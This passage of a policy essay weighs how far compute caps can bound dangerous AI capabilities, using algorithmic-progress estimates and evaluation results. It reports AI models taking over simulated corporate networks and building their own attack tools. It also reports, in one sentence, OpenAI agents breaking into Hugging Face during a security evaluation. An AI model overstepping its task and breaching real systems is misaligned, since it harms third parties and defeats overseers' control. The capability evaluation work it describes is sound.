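At 1e16 FLOP the total would be only about 20-fold. So a developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then trained larger models would appear to make algorithmic progress every year without changing the algorithm. A series of increasingly large modern Transformers gains 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers.

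Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds this persuasive but notes that the experiments stop at 1e18 FLOP, so the result relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Better data probably explains why models improved over the year before the essay, which scale can't explain because training compute barely grew. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gain came from data, though he thought changes to the algorithms themselves were beginning to matter more.

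Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using the newest of both made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57-fold progress a year. They warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text in addition to good text.

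In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have brought less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. That rate matches Cotra's figure, though it excludes gains from better data. He checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He attributes the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (sixfold), better learning algorithms (fivefold), more efficient use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (eightfold). Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP required, by 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and more efficient chip use make an attack more affordable but do not help anyone stay under a compute cap.

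The table applies the rates to an ability that takes 1e24 FLOP to train today. A gaming card running at 1e14 FLOP/s does about 3e21 FLOP in a year, and the last column gives the time until that much compute would be enough to train the ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018 | 1.3-fold | 22 |
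| Patel and Han | Recipes and data at 1e19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold | 5 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.5 |
| Scher | Catching up with a fixed test score | 16- to 60-fold | 1.4 to 2 |

The slow estimates near the top are largely compatible with the fast ones at the bottom, because the slow ones leave out most of what developers do after pretraining and barely cover copying a stronger model. A treaty's drafters would have to plan for the fast estimates, at least while developers can copy stronger models.

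### Different rates for different capabilities

All of these estimates use general text or broad collections of tests, and there is good evidence that the rate differs between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable on six benchmarks for a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of them, the relation fitted to older models still described newer ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising. A single rate for all six would have been too high for most and too low for mathematics.

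Breaking into networks probably resembles mathematics more than the stable benchmarks, because a computer can check the result and developers can generate unlimited practice. The same is true of much AI research. Advising a novice on biological weapons depends more on knowledge, and progress there might come mostly from collecting the right texts. None of the estimates applies to biological design models, whose data and training methods have developed separately.

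The biological anchors framework has a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor, but not for each capability. Epoch AI's interactive model comes closer to a capability-specific rate. It starts with the rate for image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplies it by a factor for the difference between that field and transformative AI. The model could use a factor for hacking instead, but someone would have to measure it first.

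The rate also depends on the developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared algorithmic advances improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while the compute that different developers needed for the same capability varied by up to 61-fold. For modest capabilities, the compute needed fell by as much as 8,000-fold. A cap based on the average developer's methods could therefore be nearly two orders of magnitude too high for the best developer.

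### Training after pretraining and compute in use

Neither original method has a separate term for what happens to a model after pretraining. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out these gains, and Epoch AI explains that developers publish too little about later training for anyone to work out a trend.

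If an estimate of C\* includes only pretraining compute, a tenfold gain from later training lowers the estimate by one order of magnitude. The later training also uses compute, but possibly far less than it saves. Training a model to copy a stronger one takes even less. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model it learned from and used 3% of the compute. That counts as a 33-fold reduction only if a treaty leaves the first model's training out of the total.

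Reasoning models also use much more compute each time they answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that training a model with 10 to 100 times more compute can cut the compute needed to run it by a factor of about ten. If the reverse also holds, someone under a training cap could train with 10 to 100 times less compute and make up for it by running the model ten times as long. That would be expensive for a company with millions of customers, but it may be worth the money to an attacker who needs only one successful break-in.

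### Freezing the algorithms

A compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve, and *The Closing Window* warns that compute limits would stop working altogether if a single consumer chip became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. MIRI's draft treaty therefore restricts algorithm research as well as compute. For runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, MIRI proposes that monitors keep a list of permitted methods, all older than the treaty, and flag anything newer.

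This would make the fixed-algorithm estimates much more meaningful. At present, methods and data change before anyone can check a long extrapolation. With a frozen list, researchers could train a series of models at 1e21, 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP, test each for a stated capability, and estimate how the next one would perform. The result would still be accurate in five years, provided E, the effort after training, also stayed the same. Under a freeze on training methods alone, people could still increase E by writing better software tools around a model or running it for longer.

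Barnett thinks such a freeze would be extremely hard to enforce. Much of the research happens in small experiments and in papers that anyone can post online, so stopping it would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest the problem is somewhat easier. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, a limit on compute also slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers cannot tell which small improvements would grow with scale. The gains from data are less reassuring, since Patel and Han measured a twelvefold improvement with runs a thousand times too small for MIRI's monitors to detect.

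## What existing models reveal about the estimates

Cotra, like Barnett and Besiroglu, assigns less probability to compute levels that past training runs had reached without producing transformative AI. This reasoning fails for dangerous capabilities, because a model can have them without anyone noticing. By late 2026, though, models had shown some of those capabilities in tests, so people can now compare the estimates adapted to dangerous capabilities with real training runs.

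### Discounting the compute levels already reached

Cotra applied the discount because a transformative model would have been profitable enough for companies to spend far more than the roughly $1 million that the AlphaStar run cost. Above her cut-off at 1e23 FLOP, the share of the original probability that she kept rises with the logarithm of the compute, reaching 100% at 1e27 FLOP. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, a run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion, so nobody could infer much from the absence of such a run.

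The discount matters most for the lifetime anchor. If we ignore the skew in that anchor's distribution, the discount lowers the probability that 1e24 FLOP or less is enough from about 27% to about 1%. Cotra puts the probability removed at 30% and describes this as an update of almost a factor of two against the anchor, but removing 30% lowers the anchor's odds relative to an unaffected anchor by a factor of only 1.4.

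Barnett and Besiroglu model the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, a standard description of events that happen at random but at some average rate. The rate depends on the compute C of the latest training run:

arrivals per year = a × C^b

Every period that passes without transformative AI makes a high rate less plausible. The starting guess for a comes from the distribution of compute requirements, while b controls how gradually the discount fades. For each level of compute, the updated rate gives the probability that transformative AI would arrive within a year.

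As a simplified example, let R be the compute at which the rate reaches one arrival per year, let b be 0.5, and suppose the largest run has stayed at 1e25 FLOP for one year. The probability of seeing no transformative AI in that year is exp(−(1e25/R)^0.5). The table compares this probability with Cotra's discount, before either is rescaled to total 100%.

| Compute required | Share of probability Cotra keeps | Share kept in the Poisson example |
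|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 0% | Under 0.01% |
| 1e24 | 25% | 4% |
| 1e25 | 50% | 37% |
| 1e26 | 75% | 73% |
| 1e27 | 100% | 90% |

Setting b to 1 would make the cut-off sharper, keeping almost nothing at 1e24 FLOP and 90% at 1e26. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that they had no principled method for this update, and they treat b as a free choice.

### Why absence is weak evidence about dangers

The strength of either discount depends on how likely the capability would be to go unnoticed if it already existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some existing model has it. If it would go unnoticed only 1% of the time, seeing no sign of it lowers that probability to 1%. If it would go unnoticed 95% of the time, the probability falls only to 49%.

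Transformative AI is close to the 1% case because companies would compete to sell it, but help with biological weapons is closer to the 95% case because it has no legitimate market. If we drop Cotra's discount for biological weapons, the lifetime anchor again gives a 27% chance that MIRI's cap of 1e24 FLOP is already too high.

Hacking lies somewhere in between, since criminals make money from it. In a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI reports that sceptics reason as Cotra does. They point out that the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, led to no catastrophe, so perhaps Mythos Preview was not so dangerous either.

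The argument has some force, but the public gets these models with safeguards. In an OpenAI test, its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Successful intruders also have good reason to stay hidden. One real break-in did come to light in July 2026, but not through a market or a criminal. OpenAI's own agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI states that Astra was not involved.

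Developers and governments can test for dangers directly, but a model's failure on a test is also weak evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes simulated attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it hit that limit. The model also failed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. Anyone who had lowered the probability of a given compute level after the first Cooling Tower result would have had to raise it again.

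Even the developer may not know when it has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) replied that the company's report did not adequately support this. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, but it considered a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

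METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with all its own data, Anthropic could not date the crossing to within a few months.

### Dangerous capabilities observed so far

A success is much stronger evidence than an absence. If a model trained with C₀ FLOP achieves K, then

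C\*(K; A, E, U) ≤ C₀

for the algorithms, effort and users involved. This reverses Cotra's step. She removed the probability below a level that had failed, and here one removes the probability above a level that worked.

Developers have warned that some models might help novices make biological weapons, but no model has clearly been shown to do so. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the model giving serious help to people with a basic scientific background. In its trial, participants who planned with the model scored 2.53 times as high as a control group, below the fivefold difference that Anthropic had set as the worrying level. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August as meeting its own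 biological threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice.

The 2025 announcements put no firm upper bound on C\*. The companies could no longer show that novices would fail, which may be due as much to the tests as to the models, but neither company observed a novice succeed.

The evidence on company networks is much better. AISI's simulation The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was watching for intruders.

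AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company with separate systems for its offices, administrators and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. The models started with a network connection but no passwords, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining control of the research systems. The models ran experiments on the defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

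**AI research.** Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As the threshold allows, it based this on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from its current ones.

Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had come close to measuring this acceleration. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would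 have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the overall uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3, relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used two biological design models, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked. This capability is harmless but related to the one people worry about, and the researchers were specialists with their own laboratory.

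### How much compute these models used

Training compute is easiest to estimate for the biological design models, because their developers published the sizes. Evo has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion letters of DNA, so the usual approximation gives 1.3e22 FLOP. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters, which gives 2.2e24 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale reports about 1e24 FLOP for its protein model ESM3. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models of this kind at 1e23 FLOP, a thousandth of its threshold for general models.

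Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the training compute of the general models discussed here, so it has to be estimated from trends. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's database, which lists 5e25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, and 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o. The paper cites four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. Extending that growth from Gemini Ultra gives 1e27 to 2e27 FLOP for the largest models of April 2026 and 2e27 to 4e27 FLOP for the largest models of September 2026.

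These figures could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. GPT-4o, the largest 2024 model in the database, used less compute than Gemini Ultra. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI then built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. One can estimate Claude Opus 4's compute from Kumar and Manning's count for April 2025, when about 30 public models exceeded 1e25 FLOP but only two exceeded 1e26.

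| Date | Test case | Model | What happened | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Novice and biological weapon | Claude Opus 4 | Developer could not rule out serious help | Perhaps 1e25 to 3e26 |
| July and August 2025 | Novice and biological weapon | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | Developer applied its threshold as a precaution | At least 4e25 for GPT-5, if built on GPT-4o |
| September 2025 | Biological design model | Evo, Evo 2 | Generated genomes gave working bacteriophages | 1e22 to 2e24 |
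| April 2026 | Company network | Claude Mythos Preview | Took over a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts | 1e27 to 2e27, from the trend |
| November 2026 | AI research | Anthropic's internal models | Progress ran at about twice its former rate | About 3e27, from the trend |
| December 2026 (date of report) | Company network | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over a hardened network in every completed run | 2e27 to 4e27, from the trend |

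In 2024 Meta tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan a biological or chemical attack and found no significant uplift. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, which is also the estimate for GPT-4o. A year later OpenAI could not rule out uplift from GPT-5, which apparently started from GPT-4o's pretraining. The companies reached different conclusions about models that seem to have used the same pretraining compute. Better training after pretraining is likely part of the reason, though the companies also used different tests and standards of proof.

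### Comparing the observations with the retargeted estimates

Cotra's formula assumes 2020 algorithms, and the Direct Approach uses a 2022 scaling law, so comparing their estimates fairly with later models requires converting those models' compute into the amount that older methods would have needed. The ranges for observed compute below assume that algorithms improved threefold a year at the low end and tenfold at the high end. The conversion starts from 4e25 FLOP for the novice case and 3e27 FLOP for the network and AI research cases. The brain estimates use Cotra's central values with the range of horizons suggested earlier for each task.

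| Case | Observed, in 2020 FLOP | Brain formula | Observed, in 2022 FLOP | Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and biological weapon | 1e28 to 4e30 (warning only) | 6e30 to 2e35 | 2e27 to 1e29 (warning only) | 1e22 to 1e23 for a 300-token answer |
| Company network | 2e30 to 3e33 | 4e32 to 2e36 | 4e29 to 1e32 | 1e25 to 3e26 for 1,000 tokens; 2e36 to 3e39 for 100,000 |
| AI research | 2e30 to 3e33 | 4e33 to 5e37 | 4e29 to 1e32 | 2e29 to 2e31 for a scientific paper |
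| Biological design model | No conversion available | Undefined | No conversion available | Undefined |

If algorithms improved threefold a year, the brain formula's estimate for a network attack was between 200 and a million times too high. If they improved tenfold a year, the observation falls inside the predicted range. So even after models have taken over the network, we can't judge the formula's accuracy without knowing the rate of algorithmic progress.

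One could also use the result to set F, the compute per second, rather than to test it. With a horizon of one hour, 2e30 FLOP corresponds to a model about a twentieth the size of a human brain, and 3e33 FLOP to one about three times the size. Both sizes would have seemed reasonable guesses in 2020, though not predictions.

Davidson's framework does better on AI research. His figure of 1e32 FLOP for AI that could do perhaps 40% of research tasks is near the middle of the observed range. But its uncertainty spans seven orders of magnitude, so most outcomes would have fallen within that span. METR also measured the pace of progress, which may double well before or well after AI can do 40% of the tasks.

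The Direct Approach also comes closest on AI research. Its estimate for a paper-length text, 2e29 to 2e31 FLOP, largely overlaps the observed range. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the method estimates the compute needed to imitate a researcher, while the models at Anthropic sped up research without replacing researchers.

For the novice, the Direct Approach fails in a more worrying way, because its estimate is supposed to be an upper bound and appears to have been too low. If passing for an expert over a 300-token answer is enough, the method gives at most 1e23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. Llama 3 used several hundred times that bound, with better algorithms, and Meta still found no significant uplift. A compute cap based on the 300-token figure would have been stricter than necessary, which is safer than being too loose.

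The estimate for the network case depends heavily on the required length. The scaling law predicts that a typical human judge could recognise the writing of a model trained with 4e29 FLOP after 3,000 to 6,500 tokens, depending on the constants used. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, over ten thousand times as many. Setting the required length to the whole run would give an estimate between 1e52 and 1e58 FLOP. Some of those tokens were probably tool output, but excluding them would not correct an error of more than 20 orders of magnitude.

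A length of 1,000 tokens instead makes the estimate too low. It implies a requirement of 1e25 to 3e26 FLOP, but GPT-5.6 Sol very probably used more than that and never took over the network. The result is compatible with the rule of setting the length to the longest stretch in which a mistake can go unnoticed, since a failed command gives an attacker immediate feedback. But nobody had measured that stretch beforehand, so the rule could not have been used to make a prediction.

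### What one success proves

GPT-6 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy shows that its training compute was enough to take over that network, given OpenAI's 2026 methods and the budget AISI allowed. OpenAI trained a general model, and a developer who wanted only a model for attacking networks might need far less compute, so the takeover does not establish a minimum. Sol's failure does not establish one either, because Sol's training compute is undisclosed and it might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget.

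The estimate of 3e27 FLOP is too rough to establish where the danger begins, or that Aguirre's cap of 1e27 is safely below that point. It would also go out of date quickly. Scher measured a 16-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to catch up to an existing ability. If that rate held for three years, a training run could match Astra with about 7e23 FLOP, which is below even MIRI's cap.

Undisclosed compute also makes it hard to tell what caused the recent gains. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not sustain. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in compute does not explain Anthropic's overall acceleration. Both could be right, since Todd was writing about one model. The cause matters for a treaty because a compute cap would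 have blocked a jump that came from a larger training run but done much less about one that came from better methods. METR saw the relevant data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

The test conditions limit what the bound covers. No human defenders watched Zero Energy, its software updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it worked badly in a simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Zorz adds that most real companies rely on cloud services, which the simulation lacked. Some differences made the simulation harder to attack, because real networks also have careless employees and forgotten old machines. Against active defenders, though, the capability may still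 need more compute than anyone has used.

Whether the onset has happened depends on which test defines K. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". AISI's results for the same two models look like a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding, while Irregular's show a large but ordinary improvement.

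AISI also ran its tests with the models' safeguards turned off. This is a serious limitation for predicting attacks by ordinary users, who would have to get past the safeguards first. It matters less for setting a compute cap, which has to account for developers who never add safeguards and thieves who remove them from a stolen copy.
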